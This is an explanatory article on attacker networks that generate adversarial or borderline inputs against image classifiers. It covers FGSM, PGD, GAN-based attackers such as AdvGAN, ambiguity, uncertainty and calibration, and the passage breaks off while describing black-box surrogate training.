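# Attacker models that learn to generate borderline inputs and make classifiers err

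## Classifiers, decision borders and models that attack other models

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are learned from labelled examples. A second network, called the attacker model, can be trained to produce inputs that make the classifier fail. The classifier being attacked or tested is called the target model. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) describes an early attacker model, which takes an ordinary image and returns an altered copy that the classifier mislabels.

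Classifiers and attacker models both learn by gradient descent. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is bad. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker model's loss is low when the target model gets the answer wrong. Training computes the gradient back through the target's weights, which stay fixed, and adjusts only the attacker's weights. The resulting model can help someone evade a classifier, but the classifier's developer can also use it to find weak points and produce training data for repairing them.

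### Scores, probabilities and the border between classes

The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, also called a logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual notation, in which the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier then assigns the label with the highest probability.

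pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of the top class, here 67%, is the classifier's confidence. (Whether predictions made at 67% confidence are right 67% of the time is a separate question, called calibration.) Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so classes with equal scores also have equal probabilities. The decision border is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, and a borderline input is one close to it.

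In a simple example, a classifier assigns inputs of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, to class A or class B. The score is A's score minus B's and equals 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, so the weights are (3, 4) and the offset is −5. The classifier answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative, and the border is the straight line where the score is zero. The input (3, 1) has a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. Dividing this score by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the input's distance from the border, 8/5 = 1.6.

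*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general rule and the shortest route across the decision border, which is a step parallel to the weight vector. Here that step is (−0.96, −1.28). It has length 1.6 and ends at (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero. Any further move in the same direction changes the label to B.

A classifier's confidence can change even when an input's distance from the border does not. A score difference of 8 corresponds to a confidence of 99.97%. Dividing all the weights and the offset by ten leaves the border and the distance of 1.6 unchanged, but lowers the score difference to 0.8 and the confidence to 69%.

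In a linear classifier with more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own line of equal scores. The region that receives a given label is a polygon, or a polyhedron in higher dimensions, with these lines as its sides. The nearest side may not be the border with the second-highest-scoring class, because the distance depends on both the current gap between two scores and how steeply they diverge. In a deep network the sides are curved, and no formula gives the distance. The DeepFool algorithm approximates it by using the gradients at the current point to treat the border as flat, stepping to where that flat border would be, and repeating until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this greedy procedure may miss the smallest possible step, so its result is best read as an upper estimate of the distance.

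How far real images lie from a border depends on the classifier and on the data. Four public collections of labelled images supply most of the evidence in this field:

- MNIST: greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- Fashion-MNIST: greyscale images of clothing and shoes, in the same size and number of classes as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.
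- ImageNet: larger photographs, which the usual version sorts into 1,000 classes.

On a small MNIST network, the average step DeepFool needed was about 20% of the length of the image, taken as a vector of pixel values. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it was about 0.2%. Ordinary photographs can therefore lie very close to a border of a classifier that labels most of them correctly.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and access

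In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a label of their choosing. For every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The glossary in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has designed to cause a mistake but that still resembles a valid input to a human.

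When an input is altered, the design of the change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixels range from 0 to 1. The digits were barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The change added to an input is a perturbation, and the largest perturbation that an experiment allows is its budget. A budget means nothing without a norm, a rule for measuring size. Carlini and Wagner list the three in common use:

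| Norm | What it measures | Smallest change that takes (3, 1) to the border |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels change at all | 1 coordinate, if the size of the change is free |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 1.6 |
| L∞ | the largest change to any single pixel | 8/7, or about 1.14 |

The L∞ figure is lower than the L2 figure because L∞ lets each coordinate move by the full amount, however far the other moves. L∞ is the most common choice for images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. These budgets have since become standard.

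These norms only approximate what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that none of them measures it perfectly. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier could then recover the label.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack, which is harder, must produce one particular label, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a bus. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the target model labels as the attacker wants, so rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable.

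Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the target's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Black-box attackers commonly train a surrogate, a classifier that imitates the target, and attack that instead. This method relies on transfer, meaning that inputs that fool one model often fool another. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

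### Attacks that compute a new gradient for each input

The attacks that came before attacker models, and that still serve as the standard of comparison, use the gradient in an unusual way. Training asks how the loss changes with the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and asks how the loss changes with each pixel. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

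x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss of the target model, and ∇ₓL the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, and ε is the L∞ budget. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In the two-dimensional example, a budget of 1 moves (3, 1) to (2, 0), where the score is 1 and the label is still A, while a budget of 1.2 moves it to (1.8, −0.2), where the score is −0.4 and the label is B.

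For a two-class linear model such as this one, the method finds the most damaging change that the budget permits. For a deep network it only approximates that change, though often well enough. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a deep network mislabel 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The step thus moves many adversarial examples well past the decision border, where the network confidently assigns them to the wrong class.

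A single step can also overshoot or head the wrong way where the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient again at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step, equal in size to the budget, from the original image. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, starting from a random point within the budget.

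To see whether the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on each of several images from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at many different images, but with similar final losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their searches could have missed rare, worse inputs, but later work has largely treated projected gradient descent as the benchmark attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained to resist attack kept an accuracy of 56.1% against the one-step method and 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, so testing with the one-step method alone would have overstated its robustness. Both attacks remain in routine use. *Perturbing the Phase* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) bases its robustness tests on these two and two close variants.

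### Generative adversarial networks

Neither of these attacks leaves behind anything that could handle the next image. An attacker model does, and many attacker models borrow their training from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method for producing realistic images that has nothing to do with fooling classifiers of cats and trucks. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G takes a vector of random numbers z, the latent code, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. Their comparison was with counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. The objective is:

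min over G, max over D, of E log D(x) + E log(1 − D(G(z)))

E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over latent codes z in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the whole expression, which is high when D(x) is near 1 for real images and D(G(z)) is near 0 for generated ones. It adjusts the generator's weights to lower the expression, but these affect only the second term, so they can lower it only by making D(G(z)) larger. In his conference lecture *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow explains that games like this, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are called minimax because solving them involves minimising in an outer loop and maximising in an inner one.

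In practice, training alternates between one or more updates to D and one update to G. Early on, the discriminator's outputs for the generator's crude images are so close to 0 that the second term goes flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. The 2014 paper therefore trains the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger gradient early on. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game ends when the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The discriminator's best output is then ½ for every image. Real training can stop well short of this, for instance when the generator maps many different latent codes to the same image.

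The standard GAN objective does not train the generator to make a classifier err. To turn a GAN into an attacker, researchers add the target model as a third network, and add a term to the generator's loss that rewards the generator when the target errs or is undecided. They keep the discriminator so that the images stay realistic. Wiyatno and colleagues warn that the terminology can mislead, because "adversarial training" usually means training a classifier on adversarial examples as a defence, not the contest between generator and discriminator.

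### Searching every time or training once

Per-input attacks and attacker models solve nearly the same problem, but an attacker model does its searching in advance, during training. A per-input attack searches for the perturbation δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible for one image x, then starts over for the next image. An attacker model g is trained once to make L(x + g(x), y) large on average over a collection of images, and can then attack a new image in one forward pass. Baluja and Fischer liken this to artistic style transfer, where a network that applies the style in one pass replaced a separate search for each picture.

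Speed alone is a good reason to prefer an attacker model to a search by numerical optimisation, but not to a fast one-step method. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports the time taken to produce 1,000 adversarial examples: more than three hours by numerical optimisation, 0.06 seconds by the one-step fast gradient sign method, and less than 0.01 seconds by a trained generator. These times exclude training the generator. If training took one hour, the generator would save time overall within the first thousand images compared with optimisation, but only after more than 60 million compared with the fast gradient sign method.

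An attacker model's more distinctive advantage is that it needs the target's gradients only during its own training and can then run with no connection to the target. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". Projected gradient descent needs the target's gradients at every step for every image. If the target is a black box, a surrogate model can supply the gradients for training the attacker.

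An attacker model tailors its changes to each image less closely than a search does. A search can keep adjusting a difficult image until the classifier errs, while a trained network applies what it learned from other images and may fail. Baluja and Fischer themselves describe attacks by direct optimisation as slower than the alternatives but more powerful. However, an attacker model does not have to start from an existing image. A generator that works from a latent code alone can output pictures that are in no dataset, and a budget does not apply to them because there is no original from which to measure the change.

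## What it means for an input to be borderline

A picture made from a latent code alone comes with no original label either. If the target model gives it equal probabilities of being an 8 and a 9, the target may be at fault, or the picture may really be halfway between the two digits. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, go by the classifier's output alone: a boundary input is one to which the classifier assigns equal or nearly equal probabilities for two or more classes. People often read more into such an output than this. Five properties are easy to confuse:

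- Low confidence in one model: a particular classifier hesitates between its top classes.
- Low confidence across many models: classifiers with different designs and training data all hesitate.
- True ambiguity: more than one label is right with some probability, whatever any classifier outputs.
- Lying at the edge of the training data: few training examples resemble the input.
- Misclassification just across the border: the input has one clear label but lies slightly on the wrong side of a classifier's decision border.

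Low confidence is the only one of these properties that can be read directly from a classifier's output. Establishing the others takes more work because they depend on the task, the training data or the correct label.

### True ambiguity

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, count an input x as truly ambiguous exactly when at least two classes c satisfy

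P(c | x) > 0

P(c | x) is the probability that x belongs to class c. For example, many people might produce exactly the same scrawl, some meaning an 8 and others a 9. Even a perfectly trained expert could not tell which digit a given writer meant. Under the definition, a 1% chance of being a 9 is enough to make a likely 8 ambiguous, so anyone who wants clearly ambiguous images has to add a threshold. If every class has probability zero, the input is invalid rather than ambiguous.

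Weiss and colleagues also explain that where ambiguous inputs separate two classes, a good classifier's decision border should run through them. If a poorly trained classifier's border strays outside this ambiguous region, the classifier misclassifies the inputs between the border and the region, even though their correct label is clear. Adding these inputs to the training data should improve the classifier, while adding ambiguous inputs may not.

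Low confidence is a poor guide to ambiguity in ordinary data. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images, out of 10,000, on which a standard classifier spread its probability most evenly, and judged only 18 of them potentially ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were invalid, and others were ordinary digits that the classifier handled badly. The selection was subjective, but with so few ambiguous images, a stricter or looser standard is unlikely to change the conclusion.

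### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

True ambiguity is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines as uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and does not shrink with more data. An 8 that could be a 9 is an example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data can reduce it. A classifier has this kind of uncertainty about an unusual but legible 8 when it has seen few like it.

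A common way to estimate the two is to train several classifiers and compare their outputs. The measure is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when the probability is evenly spread:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The average of the classifiers' entropies represents aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two classifiers both give an image a 50% probability of being an 8 and a 50% probability of being a 9. The entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one classifier is instead certain the image is an 8 and the other is certain it is a 9, their average prediction is still 50% each and its entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

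In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues call an image universally ambiguous if diverse classifiers all have low confidence about it. They use 50 classifiers to train a generator to produce such images, but the generator's loss uses only the average of the 50 outputs. An image that half the classifiers confidently label an 8 and the other half confidently label a 9 would therefore score as well as one on which all 50 have low confidence.

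Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can waste labelling effort. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly chose five more to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every ordinary one. When they chose the images with the highest entropy under a single classifier, accuracy peaked at about 50%. When they chose images whose representation in the network was unlike that of the training data, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels.

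The division is less firm than these definitions suggest, because whether an input is ambiguous depends on what information it contains. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as random only until someone knows the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For instance, a recording of the pen's movement might settle whether a scrawl is an 8 or a 9.

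More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple example, in which a hidden coin toss fixes the label in region B, but all the training data come from region A, where the labels don't depend on the coin. More data from A never reduces the uncertainty about B, but one observation from B removes it. The same may be true of generated inputs. If they lie where ordinary data never fall, labelling some of them could help when collecting more ordinary data does not.

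Aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also hard to separate in practice. *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which the two kinds of measure did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar data and at predicting disagreement among human annotators. The terms are still useful for asking where uncertainty comes from, but a number labelled "aleatoric" does not show that an input is ambiguous.

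### Two collections of ambiguous images

Ordinary test sets contain very few ambiguous images, so researchers have generated them. Mukhoti and colleagues made AmbiguousMNIST with an autoencoder, which uses one network to compress an image into a latent code and another to reconstruct the image from that code. They mixed the codes of two digits and decoded the mixture. A group of MNIST classifiers labeled the resulting images, and the researchers used disagreement within the group to filter out junk. The dataset has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.

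Weiss and colleagues object that testing classifiers' uncertainty scores on a collection built with such scores is circular. They also found that 37% of the collection's supposedly ambiguous images have an unambiguous label. Their method, AmbiGuess, does not use the classifiers being tested. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, so that no third class can lie between them, and a discriminator pushes the two classes' latent codes into separate clusters. Codes from the gap between the clusters decode into mixed images. The discriminator also labels each image with a pair of probabilities, one for each class. For the test set, Weiss and colleagues kept only images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so the less likely class has a probability of at least 0.375.

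They then trained classifiers on ordinary and AmbiGuess digits together. On the AmbiGuess test digits, the top class was right 53% of the time, and the top two classes were exactly the intended pair 95% of the time. These rates are close to what near-even mixtures should produce. Classifiers can therefore learn the mixtures, but people may not see both digits in them. In one AmbiGuess image meant to lie between 0 and 1, the 1 is a barely visible line inside what most people would read as a plain 0.

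In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 annotators relabelled samples from AmbiguousMNIST and MNIST, with about six annotators per image. They disagreed on about 81% of the AmbiguousMNIST images, compared with 40% for MNIST. But on about a third of the AmbiguousMNIST images, the label annotators chose most often was not the one with the highest probability in the dataset, so the dataset's probabilities are unreliable even though most of its images are ambiguous to people.

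### Four test cases

An input can have some of the five properties without the others. The unknown object in the table is a clear picture of a shoe, given to a classifier trained only on digits.

| Input | Low confidence in one model | Low confidence across many models | True ambiguity | Edge of the training data | Misclassified just across the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digit between 8 and 9 | Often | Often | Yes | Only if training included few like it | No single right label to miss |
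| A clear 3 with a small perturbation | Only if the change stops near the border | Not necessarily | No | Unusual in detail, though close to a real image | Yes, if the change stops just past the border |
| Random noise | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | No | Far outside | No right label exists |
| An unknown object | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | No | Outside | The right label is not on the list |

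Of the four digits, only the one between 8 and 9 is truly ambiguous, and even there a classifier may be uncertain for the wrong reason. When Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary MNIST alone, the average entropy of their predictions was about seven times as high on AmbiGuess digits as on ordinary ones, but the top two classes were the two digits combined in the image only 32% of the time.

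The perturbed 3 still looks like a 3 to a person. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, count such an image as an adversarial example once the classifier changes its label, whatever the classifier's confidence. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image near the decision boundary, where the classifier has low confidence. A stronger attack can push the image well past the boundary, as the fast gradient sign method often does.

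Random noise has no correct label. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for an input that the data source could never produce, because calculating P(c | x) would mean dividing by zero. A classifier still has to output something, and networks trained on MNIST often give random noise a confidence of 91%, according to earlier work cited in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017). Lee and colleagues therefore use a generator to supply inputs from just outside the training data, and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly across the classes for these inputs. Training can thus produce low confidence at the edge of the data, but a standard classifier may not have it.

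The shoe is clear to people, but the list of labels makes it hard to classify. Mukhoti and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because a classifier was confident about them. The entropy of a standard classifier's output separated these pictures from ordinary ones no better than chance.

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 ways of detecting troublesome inputs, and three of their results on MNIST show how much detection scores differ from case to case. A score of 1 means the method separates the troublesome inputs perfectly from ordinary images, and 0.5 is chance. The invalid images are pictures of clothing and shoes.

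| What the detector measures | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Distance of the network's internal activity from that on training images | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Error when an autoencoder reconstructs the image | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The training data for this test included ambiguous images, so the ambiguous test images were familiar. Low confidence identified them well, while distance from the training data did worse than chance. For adversarial and invalid images, distance worked better than low confidence.

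### From an output of 0.5 to ambiguity

Someone who concludes that an image is ambiguous because a classifier outputs 0.5 is relying on an argument with several premises:

1. The classifier gives this image a 50% probability of being an 8 and 50% of being a 9.
2. The classifier is calibrated, so that half of all images with this output are 8s and half are 9s.
3. The calibration also holds for images of the kind to which this one belongs.
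4. Every image of that kind has the same probability of being an 8.

If all four are true, this image has a 50% chance of being an 8 and is truly ambiguous.

Checking a classifier's calibration takes more work than checking its output. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. This average can hide large calibration errors near 0.5. If 100 of 10,000 test images fall in the bin around 0.5 and the classifier labels 90 of them correctly, the gap in that bin is 40 percentage points, but it adds only 0.4 points to the total.

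Of the premises, the third is the least likely to hold for generated images. Guo and colleagues assume that a classifier's calibration and test data come from the same distribution. A generator trained to make the classifier output 0.5 produces images from a different distribution, and it will exploit any flaw in the classifier that produces that output. Suppose that 20 ordinary test images receive an output of 0.5 and that ten are 8s and ten are 9s, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them. A generator could then produce 1,000 images that everyone reads as an 8 and that also receive 0.5. The result on the test images would still be correct, but it would not show whether the classifier is calibrated on the generated ones. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that treating 0.5 as the ideal output for an ambiguous image assumes a calibrated model.

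Even if a classifier were calibrated on the generated images as a group, a score of 0.5 would not show that any particular image is ambiguous. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, stress that a calibrated score is an average over all inputs that receive it. If a calibrated classifier gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, everyone in one subgroup could have cancer while only 20% of another did. Similarly, a classifier that output 0.5 for every image in an equal mixture of perfectly clear 8s and 9s would be calibrated on that mixture, even though none of the images would be ambiguous.

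The argument therefore requires calibration on this specific kind of input, defined narrowly enough that all its members have the same label probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that estimating these probabilities for individual inputs is impossible in general, although having several labels for each input makes it easier. For generated images, this means asking people to label them. Using more classifiers makes it less likely that the 0.5 is peculiar to one model, but classifiers trained on similar data can share a flaw, as the transfer of adversarial examples between models shows.

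### From high confidence to clarity

A classifier can be confident about an input that is not clear, such as noise or a strongly perturbed image. This can also happen with familiar inputs, because of how people prepare the labels. When annotators disagree, people usually keep only the majority's choice. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, one label is right 70% of the time and another 30%, so every point gets the same majority label. Training a network on these labels pushes its confidence there toward 100%.

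Standard calibration made this worse. Tao and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, chosen to fit the labels. The calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn in the true 70:30 proportion. The classifier would have passed a normal calibration test while becoming more overconfident about ambiguous points. One label per input can be enough to fix this. In their experiments on images and text, calibrating with one randomly drawn annotator's label per input worked as well as using the full distribution of labels.

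### Hard for the model, hard for people

An input that is "hard to interpret" may be hard for the model, for people, or for both. The perturbed 3 is hard only for the model. The noisy digits that Szegedy and colleagues tested were hard for people even when the network classified them correctly. A digit that looks partway between an 8 and a 9 can be hard for both.

People can find an input difficult even when it isn't ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues equate difficulty with ambiguity only in simple domains, such as reading digits, where people know the subject perfectly. A medical scan may puzzle a layperson but be obvious to a radiologist, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic and comes from the layperson's lack of knowledge.

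The right response to a hard input depends on why it is hard. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this with a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image is hard because it shows an implant unlike anything in the training data, a human expert can label it and it can be added to the training set. If the image holds too little information for anyone to decide, the system can report a probability and the patient can choose whether to have further tests. If the image is not an ultrasound at all, the system should make no prediction.

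## Training a network to alter a given input

An attacker model that alters an existing image starts with one whose label is known. If people would still give the altered image that label, any other answer from the target model is a mistake rather than a reasonable reading of an ambiguous image. The attacker has to change the target's answer while changing the image very little. These aims conflict, and attacker designs differ mainly in how they balance them.

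### Putting a price on change

Baluja and Fischer call their attacker an adversarial transformation network. It takes an image x and outputs an altered image x′. Training minimises the sum of two parts:

loss = β · distance(x′, x) + distance(f(x′), goal)

The first part measures how much the image has changed. The second measures how far f(x′), the list of probabilities that the target model gives for the altered image, is from the goal, the list that the attacker should make it give. Both distances are L2. The similarity weight β sets the penalty for changing the image.

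Each training step first runs the original image through the target classifier. A fixed rule converts the resulting probabilities into the output the target should give for the altered image. The attacker then alters the image, the target classifies the altered version, and the gradient of the loss passes back through the frozen target to the attacker. The training images need no labels because the desired output is computed from the target's own probabilities. Each attacker learns to make the target predict one particular label, so covering all ten MNIST digits takes ten networks.

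The simplest goal would give the chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Baluja and Fischer use a milder one, which they call reranking. Their rule replaces the chosen class's probability with 1.5 times the highest probability in the list, then rescales the list to add up to 1. Suppose the target's output for an image is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and the attacker's chosen class is the third:

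1. The highest probability is 0.80, and 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.20.
2. Replacing the third entry gives (0.80, 0.15, 1.20), which adds up to 2.15.
3. Dividing by 2.15 gives the goal, (0.37, 0.07, 0.56).

The third class now ranks first and the true class second. The other classes keep their order, so the attacker can succeed with a smaller change to the image than if it had to drive all their scores to zero.

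The rule also puts the goal close to the decision border. However confident the target was about the original input, the goal makes the chosen class 1.5 times as probable as the class that originally ranked first, a score difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the target gave the true class almost 100%, the goal is roughly 60% for the chosen class and 40% for the true one. An attacker that met its goal exactly would produce inputs slightly on the wrong side of the border.

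Baluja and Fischer trained three network designs against an MNIST classifier, each with three similarity weights. As the weight fell from 0.010 to 0.001, the success rate rose from 62–69% to 89–96%:

| Similarity weight β | Altered images given the chosen label | Of these, images with the original label in second place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 61.8–69.1% | 91.7–95.5% |
| 0.005 | 77.7–84.1% | 93.4–96.6% |
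| 0.001 | 89.2–95.9% | 95.3–97.5% |

As the weight fell, the attacks succeeded more often, but the images looked less like the original digits. At both lower weights, the attackers could turn a 0 into an image that the target classified as a 1, but they never did so at the highest weight.

Another of their experiments shows that a success rate can mislead when nothing limits the damage to the image. They gave 1,000 digits to all ten attackers. All ten succeeded for 283 of the digits when each worked on the original, and for 741 when they worked in sequence, each altering the previous one's output. But by the ninth alteration most of the images were badly degraded and usually unrecognisable. Each attacker had faded the original digit a little more, which made the next attacker's task easier.

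### Redrawing the image or adding to it

An attacker can output a whole new version of the image or only a perturbation to add to it. Baluja and Fischer tried both on Inception ResNet v2, an ImageNet classifier, with four chosen labels: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. Training an attacker took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier.

The networks that redrew the image succeeded on 57–92% of 1,000 test images, depending on the design and the label. Those that added a perturbation succeeded on 43–86% for three of the labels, but on at most 0.2% for "volcano". Each of these networks added roughly the same perturbation to every image, often along the edges or in a corner. One trained to produce the label "soccer ball" drew part of a faint ball in the same place on every picture.

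The redrawing networks altered each picture differently. They could not reproduce fine detail exactly, so their output would contain some error in detailed areas anyway, and placing the adversarial changes there added little to the loss. In a photograph of a dog, for example, many of the networks left the sky almost untouched and made substantial changes around the edges of the dog's face.

### Adding a discriminator

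The L2 distance between two images is a crude measure of whether the second still looks natural. Xiao and colleagues therefore added a discriminator in their attacker, AdvGAN. The generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The sum x + G(x) then goes to both the discriminator D and the frozen target model. The loss has three terms:

L = L_adv + a · L_GAN + b · L_hinge

- L_adv is low when the target model gives the altered image the chosen label.
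- L_GAN is the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), the usual GAN objective with altered images in place of wholly generated ones. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a variant based on squared errors, which trains more stably.
- L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c). It is zero while the L2 length of the perturbation is below a chosen bound c, and above that it grows with the excess.

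The constants a and b set the relative importance of the second and third terms.

For L_adv, Xiao and colleagues took a margin loss from Carlini and Wagner:

L_adv = max(highest score of any other class − score of the chosen class, 0)

Suppose the true class has a score of 5 and the chosen class a score of 2. The loss is 3, and its gradient changes the image to raise the chosen class's score and lower the true class's. When the two scores are equal, the image is on the decision border and the loss is 0. If the chosen class's score rises further above the true class's, the loss and its gradient stay at 0, so this term no longer changes the image. Carlini and Wagner's general version can require the chosen class to lead by some margin before this happens. AdvGAN sets that margin to 0.

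Unlike the margin loss, a classifier's ordinary training loss, −log p, keeps falling as p, the probability of the desired class, approaches 1. An attacker trained on it therefore continues to push an image deeper into the wrong class after the label has changed. The margin loss stops acting once the image crosses the border. The other two terms may then draw the image back towards the original until the margin loss starts acting again.

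A search on a single image with this loss should therefore end near the border. A trained generator may be less exact because it uses the same weights for every image. Images that have already crossed the border add nothing to the margin term, so training concentrates on those that have not, and a weight change that moves a difficult image toward the border can push an easy one well past it.

To find out which parts of the loss mattered, Xiao and colleagues trained simpler versions on MNIST with the same L∞ budget of 0.3:

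| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| L_adv plus the length of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| L_adv plus L_hinge | 91.1% |
| All three terms | 98.3% |

The first version resembles Baluja and Fischer's loss, though without reranking. It penalises every perturbation, however small, while the hinge term lets the generator use any length up to c without penalty. This may explain the gain of 4.9 percentage points. The further gain of 7.2 points from the discriminator is harder to explain, since the discriminator is meant to make images realistic, not to make the target err. It may help by stabilising training.

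A discriminator may not help attacks succeed in general. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) also combined a discriminator's loss with one that rewarded errors by the target, and got worse results than with the error-rewarding loss alone. They attacked ImageNet classifiers and limited the perturbation differently, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. But the evidence that a discriminator helps attacks succeed comes from one small comparison on MNIST.

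AdvGAN, trained with access to the target's gradients, succeeded in 99.3% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It also succeeded on all 100 images in a test against Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and people found the altered images about as realistic as the originals. Neither classifier had defences, and AdvGAN succeeded far less often against classifiers trained to resist attack.

AdvGAN's best-known advantage is its speed on new images, though Xiao and colleagues' timings exclude training. *GE-AdvGAN* (2024) reports that a successor to AdvGAN processes 2,217.7 images a second, compared with 1.3 to 13.4 for five other attacks. That figure also excludes training time.

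### Attacking a target without its gradients

In their first approach to black-box targets, Xiao and colleagues collected images that the target had not been trained on, recorded its outputs for them, and trained a surrogate to give the same outputs. They then trained AdvGAN against this surrogate, which they kept fixed.

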